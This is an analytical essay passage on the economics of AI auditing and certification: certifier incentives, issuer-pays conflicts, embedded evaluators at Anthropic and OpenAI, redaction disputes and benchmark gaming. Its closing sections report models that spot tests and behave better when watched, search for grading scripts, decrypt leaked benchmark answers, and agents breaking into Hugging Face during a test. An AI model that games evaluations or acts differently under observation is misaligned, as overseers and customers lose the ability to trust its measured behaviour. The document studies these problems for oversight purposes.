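Ding has little direct evidence that safety warnings have this effect. He discusses Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software, but says it's impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Competitors do respond to other news of progress. For example, OpenAI reported starting a project on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The argument is strongest for tests of dangerous skills. A rival would learn much less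 about the developer's research from a certificate showing that a model is honest with bank customers.

### A certifier that reveals nothing

Even if developers want certificates, the certifier may not want to reveal much. Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) shows that under certain conditions, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard.

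Suppose the same models have quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each developer knows its own model's quality. The certifier charges 0.5 and gives an identical certificate to every developer that pays. If all of them pay, a certified model is worth 0.5 on average and sells for 0.5, so the developer has nothing left after the fee. But buyers assume that a model without a certificate is the worst possible and offer 0 for it, so the developer can't do better by refusing. With a fee of 0.49, each developer would be slightly better off paying. When every model is certified this way, buyers learn nothing about quality, and the certifier collects the entire value of the market.

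A certifier that published each model's exact quality would earn only a quarter of what it earns by revealing nothing. Its most profitable fee would be 0.25, which only the better half of developers would pay, so it would collect 0.125 per developer in the market.

This outcome depends on buyers thinking badly of any seller without a certificate. Stahl and Strausz (2017) explain that this belief is more natural when sellers pay for certification, because buyers can then suspect that a seller without a certificate has something to hide. If buyers pay instead, they can infer nothing about the product from a missing certificate.

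Competition can end this arrangement. Suppose a second certifier offers to publish exact quality for a fee of 0.1. A developer with a model of quality 1 would keep 0.9 instead of nothing, so it switches. The average quality behind the uninformative certificate falls, the next-best developers leave too, and the certificate ends up worth very little. Lizzeri finds that competition can lead to full disclosure. But buyers must be able to tell the informative certifier from the uninformative one, which is difficult when neither publishes how often its certified models fail.

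Lizzeri's result also takes quality as fixed. A developer that can improve its model has no reason to do so if everyone gets the same certificate. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that certifiers have to reveal something to give producers an incentive to improve. In *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, where producers can improve quality, a monopoly certifier gives buyers a blurred signal of it.

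A simple pass mark needn't be a trick, though. Asseyer and Weksler study sellers who don't know their own quality at first, as AI developers often don't. A profit-seeking certifier with a very precise test charges a high fee that only some sellers pay, so buyers can't tell whether an uncertified seller did badly on the test or never took it. A less precise test can give the market more information, because the fee is lower and more sellers take it. They mention the Energy Star label, which has only a few grades but covers 96% of the American dishwasher market. Underwriters Laboratories is also reluctant to share detail, and *Coarse Grades* notes that pass/fail certifiers like it typically keep exact results confidential. An alignment certifier might similarly attract more developers with a pass mark than with a full list of scores, although the bank would lose the sub-scores it needs to compare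 models.

### The January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Each higher level gives the auditor more access and time, and leaves the developer fewer ways to hide a problem.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model from the outside, and some internal documents | Policies that staff ignore; systems the developer doesn't mention | $300,000 to $600,000 |
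| 2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internal workings, safety documents, and staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample; sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

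At Level 1, the auditor mostly relies on the developer's claims about what it can't test. At Level 2, it repeats some of the developer's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. In January 2026 the group thought Level 2 would become practical by the middle of the year. It thought Level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon.

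The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Unintended behaviour includes a model pursuing the wrong goal, so the audits could cover a model's values. But the scheme prioritises severe harm. When the group compared its categories with 300 recorded AI incidents, it treated invented citations in a book as too minor to count. A model that occasionally gives one-sided overdraft advice might also get little attention.

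The commercial case begins with the market for lemons, where buyers can't tell good products from bad. An audit would let careful developers prove that they are careful and win business. Others would follow, and eventually a developer would need an audit to enter the market. This is close to the unravelling argument, so it has the same weaknesses. If legal risk discourages disclosure, or customers can't tell a strict audit from a lenient one, careless developers can keep quiet without losing much.

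The group accepts that customer demand won't be enough, because some developers (it cites Safe Superintelligence) have little interest in selling to businesses, and others may gain in the short term by cutting corners. It therefore wants governments to require audits for some of the AI they buy. It also worries that if only some developers take part, they will bear the costs while the rest undercut them.

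### What developers have commissioned

According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI auditing in the full sense they propose didn't exist in December 2025, but a few examples came close. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first Level 1 audits, though METR employees contributed to their paper. Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on its gpt-oss models, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems.

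Most other evaluations were much shallower. Evaluators usually had the same access as an ordinary customer or programmer, and examined a model only once, even if it later changed. They mainly measured what models could do, although they increasingly tested tendencies such as deception. Developers sometimes didn't name the evaluators they used, which makes little sense if the purpose was to impress customers.

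Developers have been much more willing to describe their own safety practices. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025. Such a plan costs relatively little, and the developer decides what goes into it.

If audits brought in large customers, a fee of $1 million or less shouldn't have stopped companies of this size. Their reluctance suggests they expected smaller gains than the proposal describes, or were more worried about delay, secrecy and lawsuits. But auditors were scarce and had no agreed standards, so some developers may have wanted a deeper audit and found nobody to do it. *The Launch of AVERI* describes plans for pilot audits by Brundage's new organisation, which could help distinguish between these explanations.

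The purchases will soon be harder to interpret, because the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors whether or not customers ask for an audit.

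## Who pays the evaluator and who decides what is published

A developer that hires an auditor under the White House accord will choose the firm, agree on what it examines and pay its bill. This arrangement is called issuer-pays, after the bond market, where the company that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it. The developer can hire a different auditor the next year, so the auditor has a financial reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be.

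Suppose an evaluator makes $3 million a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If a harsh report creates a 40% chance of losing the client immediately, its expected cost to the evaluator is 0.4 × $15 million, or $6 million. A soft report avoids that cost but risks later exposure. If exposure would cost the evaluator $30 million in lost business, the soft report is more profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%, which could easily be the case for a fault that appears only in rare situations.

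The developer can also benefit from choosing the evaluator when all the candidates are honest. Suppose each of six evaluators has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault in a model, and their mistakes are independent. If someone else assigns the evaluator, the model has a 20% chance of a clean report. If the developer can get a preliminary opinion from all six and hire the most favourable, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%.

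### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors but began charging issuers around 1970. By the 2000s, banks were packaging mortgages into bonds and paying agencies such as Moody's to rate them. A bank could show a planned bond to several agencies and hire the one whose preliminary opinion it liked best. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress created, reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

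Issuer-pays was one of several causes. The agencies also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, and many investors wanted high ratings because regulations favoured highly rated bonds. The agencies' ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up much better, although issuers paid for those too. One likely reason is that thousands of companies issue corporate bonds, so an agency could afford to lose any one of them, while a few banks brought in much of the mortgage business.

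Frontier AI looks more like the mortgage business in this respect. Only six companies signed the accord, so an evaluator that upset two of them could lose a third of its potential clients.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Experimental evidence suggests that changing who chooses and pays an auditor can help. The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to have their emissions measured every year by an auditor they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state's pollution regulator.

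They divided 473 factories at random. The usual system continued at 240 of them, and the other 233 got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

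Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot and dust). The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

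The factories responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories in the usual system, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The experiment can't show how much each change to the system contributed, because the factories got all the changes together.

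### What would transfer to AI

Much the same incentives apply to AI evaluators. An evaluator has less reason to hide a fault if it can't lose a client by reporting it. It also has more reason to test properly if it expects someone to repeat its tests.

The re-checks would be harder to copy, because two competent AI evaluators can score the same model differently, while two engineers who put a probe in the same chimney should get roughly the same reading. A re-check would need the same model version, settings, scenarios and judge as the original test. Even then, agreement between the evaluators wouldn't prove that either was right, because a model that can detect tests could behave differently during both.

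Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could close a factory. There is no agreed limit on how often a model may mislead its users, and the accord has no penalties. A more truthful report might therefore change a developer's behaviour less than it changed a factory's, unless customers or regulators acted on it.

Re-checking one audit in five would mean about one re-check a year for the accord's six developers, too few to reveal a pattern of lenient reports. Re-checks are better suited to certificates for finished products, such as AIUC-1. If 500 vendors held one, the same rate would give 100 re-checks a year, and a scheme could assign vendors at random to several competing audit firms. The bank in the earlier example might benefit from a Gujarat-style system for its vendor's agent well before anyone could run one for the underlying model.

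### Too many SOC 2 reports, too quickly

Accountants rely on a different safeguard, peer review, in which one firm inspects a sample of another's work. The SOC 2 business has strained this safeguard. Software now collects much of a vendor's evidence and helps fill in standard documents, so a firm can produce reports faster than its staff can consider them carefully. A firm with ten auditors who each work 220 days a year can spend about two auditor-days on each report if it issues 1,000 a year.

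In 2026 the AICPA gave peer reviewers guidance on this problem. According to CertPro, which sells compliance services, the AICPA advises reviewers to look at several SOC 2 examinations when a firm performs many. It also advises them to check how the firm uses templates and automated tools, and whether the firm adapts its tests to each client's risks. The AICPA planned to expand its oversight of peer reviews involving SOC 2 from 1 June.

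Vendors have helped to cause careless SOC 2 reports by choosing auditors for speed and price. If a bank's purchasing department only checks that a report exists, the vendor gains nothing by paying for a careful one. Peer review can catch some of the bad work, but an accounting firm normally chooses and pays its own peer reviewer, who then has a milder form of the firm's own conflict of interest. A careless alignment certificate would be even easier to produce, because the profession has no settled procedure for a reviewer to check it against.

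### Anthropic hires one of its customers

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much deeper access than a SOC 2 auditor gets. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer while it trains and uses its models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, including watching training, following decisions and talking to staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

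On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation.

Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company acknowledges money from a pooled fund or a government would be better, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

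Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, which gives it some protection that a small evaluator lacks. Its other ties may matter more than the fee. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that frightened them away from Claude could hurt its own sales. But it also knows how companies use these models, which could help it find faults that a bank would care about. A pooled fund would remove the fee but leave Accenture's other ties in place.

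### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. The terms below come from the evaluators' announcements and from OpenAI's description, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
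| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) | Six weeks; no payment; no published results on internal-only models |

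These assessments come much closer to testing value alignment than a SOC 2 report does. Apollo Research, for example, will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining its controls, and whether the model does this when OpenAI's staff use it (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). None of the four will produce a score that a bank could use to compare suppliers.

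According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit and its staff accept no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must still approve each person Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. Mowshowitz also passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly turned down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But a developer might offer to buy an evaluator as well as pay it fees, and a disclosure rule that covered only fees would not reveal the possible acquisition.

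An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the developer's goodwill, because its reputation depends on seeing things that outsiders can't. OpenAI plans a broader second assessment with Transluce in early 2027. If Transluce wants that access, it has a reason to avoid upsetting OpenAI, even without a fee.

### How much the evaluators can see

Several researchers argue that OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who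 approaches them.

That restriction matters because an employee with bad news about a safety test may not want the company to know who passed it on. Von Arx's point about messages is also strong, because they can show which objections a company ignored when it made the decisions recorded in its official documents.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research considers the terms of its pilot with OpenAI too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce likewise says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

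OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for voluntarily starting with capable evaluators, but he doesn't think the pilot meets Altman's pledge. His assessment seems fair. A six-week trial can be a sensible first step, but customers shouldn't treat it as the access OpenAI promised.

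The lack of standards is also becoming a weaker excuse, because the AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot.

### The dispute over publication

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Both companies then privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

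The companies say their concern is trade secrets. An evaluator who spends months inside Anthropic could learn a training method that would be very valuable to OpenAI. Reuters reports that the ideas under discussion included having the developer's staff observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Both would have drawbacks. Employees may say less when a colleague is listening. An evaluator that can serve only one developer at a time can't easily compare developers, and it depends more heavily on that developer. A narrower rule could bar an evaluator's individual staff from moving between developers for some months but let the evaluator serve several at once.

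The two people said that, until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control. One added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it doesn't seek to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

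Anthropic's exception for new firms is awkward because a new evaluator needs the right to publish more than an experienced one does, since the experienced one already has a reputation and can threaten to quit. If a new firm's report contains mistakes, Anthropic could publish a correction instead of withholding approval.

OpenAI's terms seem to have improved since 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from earlier contracts, which required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything and treated their findings about unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. Under the new agreements, OpenAI can request redactions, but Apollo Research says OpenAI can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable.

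Apollo and Transluce can also say when redactions affect their conclusions. Suppose half of all evaluations find a serious problem, and a developer demands heavy redactions in 60% of those reports and 30% of the others. A reader who learns that a report is heavily redacted should raise the chance of a serious problem from 50% to 67%. The developer therefore loses some trust by redacting, which gives it a reason to redact less. If the evaluator couldn't disclose the redactions, readers might assume that a heavily redacted report had found little.

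But readers still wouldn't know what the problem was. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but a reader might reasonably wonder whether the information was embarrassing or just wrong.

Delay can also reduce a report's value. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but if the finding is that a model misleads customers, secrecy protects only the developer. If OpenAI had 90 days to fix a problem found at release and replaced the model after four months, a bank using the model would learn of the problem about a month before the replacement.

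### METR's money and Anthropic's redactions

METR shows that an evaluator can raise substantial funding without developers' money. It runs mainly on donations, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments raised over six months. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* notes that METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it a significant amount of free model use. Developers therefore can't punish METR by cancelling a contract fee, but people who donate to reduce AI risk may prefer evaluators who find such risk.

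From August to October, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

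The explanation is plausible here, because competitors would want evidence about how a company accelerates its research, and publishing it could also make the race between developers more dangerous. A source with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information developers consider most valuable can overlap with what evaluators need to judge risk. The explanation would be much weaker for a test of honesty, because an evaluator can report that a model misled users in 3% of difficult conversations without revealing how the developer trained it.

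Anthropic's redactions didn't prevent criticism. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could also list important evidence it wasn't able to discuss. Readers therefore got METR's opinion and a fair idea of how much was missing, but they couldn't check the reasoning.

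An earlier METR project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, worked similarly. Developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, received private reports, and then approved which confidential information METR could publish. In both projects, METR's funding protected it from pressure over fees, but the developers kept control of the evidence.

One partial solution is to send the full report to someone who can act on it. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent. A government regulator would be less tied to OpenAI's commercial interests. Under the Illinois audit law, full reports will go to a regulator from 2028.

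### Who counts as independent

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai gives the example of a firm that reviews safety controls it helped to design. Without these definitions, two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

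Desai proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent quality checks, with accreditation where appropriate. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, so rules like these could bring it business. They might also exclude non-profit evaluators that have never needed accreditation, including some that take no money from developers. She accepts that auditors and technical evaluators have different skills and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

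Her criticism is valid despite her commercial interest. Under a disclosure rule, Accenture would have to describe its business with Anthropic in every report, where a bank could see it. But disclosure would not remove the conflict of interest, and the SOC 2 problems arose in a profession that already had standards for independence and quality.

### Comparing the remedies

Each common remedy removes part of the dependence and leaves another part:

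| Remedy | Who bears the cost | What it improves | Which conflict remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central funding | Developers through a levy, or taxpayers | No developer can withhold the fee | The developer may still choose the evaluator and control access |
| Random assignment | Usually the developer, at a fixed fee | The developer can't shop for a lenient evaluator | The developer can still limit access and publication |
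| Accreditation | Evaluators, who pass it on to clients | Removes some incompetent or badly conflicted firms | The developer can choose the most lenient accredited firm |
| Buyer-pays | Companies that use AI | The evaluator's income comes from people who rely on the report | Buyers may want an easy pass, and the developer controls access |
| Insurer-pays | Insurers, then customers through premiums | The payer loses money if the evaluation misses an insured risk | Nobody pays to find harms the policy doesn't cover |

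Central funding and random assignment work best together, as in Gujarat. A levy of $6 million a year on each of the accord's six developers would raise $36 million, enough for a $5 million audit of each and $6 million of re-checks. If contributions were voluntary, each developer would be tempted to let the others pay, so a government would probably have to make the levy compulsory. Whoever ran the fund would also have power over evaluators, and a government that disliked a developer's values could use that power against the developer.

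Random assignment requires several evaluators that could do the job equally well, and embedded work is still too specialised for that. Apollo Research looks for hidden misbehaviour while Goodfire studies models' internal workings, so randomly assigning one to do the other's job could produce a worse assessment than letting OpenAI choose. A public body could instead choose the evaluator based on skill and let the developer object only to specific security risks or conflicts of interest.

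When buyers pay for an evaluation, they have trouble splitting the cost. A $5 million evaluation would cost 1,000 banks only $5,000 each, but each bank would be better off if the other 999 paid and someone passed on the result. A subscription service could try to keep its results private, but then the public and small companies that couldn't afford to subscribe would learn nothing. Some buyers also don't want strict grades, such as the investors who needed top-rated bonds.

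An insurer has better reasons to want accurate results, at least for the losses it covers. But it may keep those results to itself, because knowing which agents fail lets it price policies better than its competitors. A bank could see that one vendor pays a higher premium without learning why. The insurer also has little reason to test for harms that rarely lead to claims, such as needless overdrafts.

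Any of these arrangements would also need a rule on publication. The rule could let evaluators publish their conclusions and failure rates without approval, limit redactions to specific trade secrets and security details, and send disputes to someone the developer doesn't employ. A bank that wants to know how often a model misleads customers might care more about these protections than about who paid for the test.

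## How scores can be gamed

An evaluator free from developer pressure may still publish a misleading score, because the developer controls the model being tested. Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Developers have little reason to game a score that buyers ignore, but once an extra point on an honesty test brings in sales, they will look for the easiest way to get it.

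### What happens when a score becomes valuable

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to AI benchmarks. A designer decides how much each test item counts, and a developer then spends money on whatever raises the total score most cheaply.

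In a small version of the model, a developer can raise its score by q points of real quality and g points of gaming:

S = q + g.

Suppose q points of quality cost $2,500q² and g points of gaming cost $625g². Each further point of either costs more than the last, and for the same number of points, gaming costs a quarter as much as quality. If a point on the score is worth $10,000 in profit, the developer improves quality until its marginal cost, $5,000q, reaches $10,000, at q = 2. It games the score until the marginal cost of gaming, $1,250g, reaches $10,000, at g = 8.

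| Value of one point | Real quality | Gaming | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| $10,000 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| $20,000 | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Gaming accounts for four-fifths of the rise in score in every row, but the gap between score and quality widens as the score becomes more valuable. Quality also improves, but at a high cost. In the middle row, the developer spends $50,000, including $40,000 on gaming. If a point of real quality is worth $10,000 to buyers, they get $20,000 of benefit from that spending.

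Buyers who knew these costs could treat a ten-point rise as two points of quality, but only if all developers had the same costs and were equally willing to game. A rival that improves quality at half the cost and refuses to game would gain four points in both quality and score. It would score six points below the developer that gained only two points of quality.

The example also assumes that gaming doesn't interfere with work on quality. If the same engineers do both, and this adds a cost of $625 × q × g, the quality gain falls from 2 points to about 1.1. If the added cost is $1,250 × q × g, the developer stops improving quality but still raises its score by 8 points through gaming.

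*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six developers and 51 groups of customers. The developers were not programmed to cheat, but they learned from their results that chasing the benchmarks raised scores faster than serving customers did. Because the benchmarks rewarded a different mix of abilities from the one customers needed, scores and customer satisfaction diverged. This gap is partly built into the simulation, so the study is better evidence of how gaming could start than of how large the gap gets.

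### Training on the test

The crudest way to game a score is to train a model on the test questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that training on examples that closely resemble them can have much the same effect. This kind of training is harder to prove.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it can help a model to train on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The researchers trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data, keeping the total amount of training the same. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely follow the Arena's rankings. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

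Cheating is harder to define for an alignment test. A developer could train its model on 5,000 invented conversations in which customers ask about overdrafts and cheaper loans. This might make the model more honest about everything, which is what buyers wanted, or it might raise the score by making the model honest only in conversations that follow this pattern. In either case the model might pass 95% of the familiar scenarios, and only new scenarios by a different author would reveal the difference.

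Secret questions don't help much if the developer can get them. *The Benchmark Trap* recounts that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and that the partners agreed not to disclose the funding until OpenAI released its o3 model. OpenAI gave only a verbal promise not to train on the questions. It may well have kept the promise, but a buyer reading the score had no way to check.

A model can also get test answers without its developer's help. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. The test's answers had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

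### Testing many versions and reporting the best

Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few developers test several private versions of a model and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to releasing Llama 4 in 2025. To see what this was worth, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points either way, so the difference was probably luck, but a developer allowed to withdraw the lower score could have kept the luck. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same site.)

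If a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model and reports only the highest alignment score, that score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations of the test's random error above the true score. When the standard deviation is 2 points, the reported score is about 3 points too high. With two variants the excess is about 1 point, and with 27 it is about 4.

That calculation assumes that each variant's error is independent, but real variants tend to get the same questions wrong. If half of the variance in the errors is common to all ten, the excess drops to about 2.2 points. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) estimates that 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones. The paper also examines 394 claims that one model beat the model ranked just below it on another public leaderboard.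 In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even if no one had selected among variants.

Choosing among variants isn't dishonest in itself. If the true quality of the ten variants has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the test error does too, the winner will score about 4.4 points above the average variant. About half of that gap is real and the rest is test error, so the developer has picked a better model but overstated how much better it is.

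A pass mark makes repeated attempts more tempting. In the earlier contract example, an agent that fell just short of the required honesty had about a 12% chance of passing one test. If its vendor could run ten separate tests and submit the best result, the chance of passing would rise to about 72%.

### Choosing the judge, the measure and the categories

A developer may be able to improve its score by choosing a different judge, without needing a second variant. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), changing the judge model raised the measured rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4% on the same set of Gemini's answers. The two judges agreed on whether Gemini had refused for almost 98% of answers, so they differed mainly on which of the other answers were unsafe. Changing the judge had much less effect on the difference between two versions of the prompts, which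 went from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points. A buyer can therefore trust differences measured by one judge more than a standalone rate quoted by a developer.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on requests about biological research and compared overall refusal rates with a statistic called Youden's J. For a model that should refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones, J is

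the share of dangerous requests refused − the share of harmless requests refused.

A model that refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 85% of harmless ones has a J of 0.05, while one that refuses 60% and 5% has a J of 0.55. Real models on the benchmark differed almost this much. Kimi K2.6 refused most often but had a J near zero, and Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 despite refusing about half as often. Each developer could advertise either its refusal rate or its J, whichever looked better, without altering any data.

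Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, expect developers to influence tests mainly by shaping what they cover. A developer whose models are good at refusing criminal requests would want several categories about crime and none about sales advice. That selection could raise its score without anyone adjusting the weights after seeing the results. Influencing the selection is particularly easy when the developer is paying for the test.

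### Certifying one version and selling another

The version of a model that earns a score may not be the one customers get. In April 2025, Meta promoted the Arena ranking of a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation but released a different version for download. Singh and colleagues note that Arena didn't guarantee that a ranked model matched the one on sale.

A vendor can have ordinary reasons to test its agent on one setting and sell it on another. For example, an agent might be more honest when the model spends longer reasoning, but cost 4 cents per conversation instead of 1 cent. For a bank with 50,000 conversations a month, the quicker setting would save $18,000 a year. The vendor could take the test with the slower setting and switch afterwards, without changing the model or misstating its name.

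Volkswagen's engineers similarly wrote software for its diesel cars that recognised the laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the difference by testing the cars on the road with portable instruments, and the scandal became public in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

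A vendor could game a test with a single line of instructions telling its agent to mention every cheaper product if the customer seems to be a tester. A more important difference from cars is that a language model can learn, without being told to, to behave differently when it seems to be tested.

### When the model recognises the test

Training rewards a model for doing well by its developer's standard, and a model can do better by working out what that standard is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that searched for the grading script during a test and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Signs of evaluation awareness appeared in 1–2% of cases in one model and reached 20.6% in later experimental models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR concluded that the agents seemed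 mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked.

Recognising a test needn't change how a model behaves, but it raises the score if the model is more careful when it thinks someone is checking. Say a model misleads customers in 10% of real conversations and in 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the evaluator will measure

2%a + 10%(1 − a).

The measured rate is 8.4% if the model spots a fifth of the tests and 5.2% if it spots three-fifths. A developer comparing two such variants would choose the second in good faith and announce an improvement, even though customers would notice no difference. A developer who repeats this over several generations may end up selecting for the ability to spot tests.

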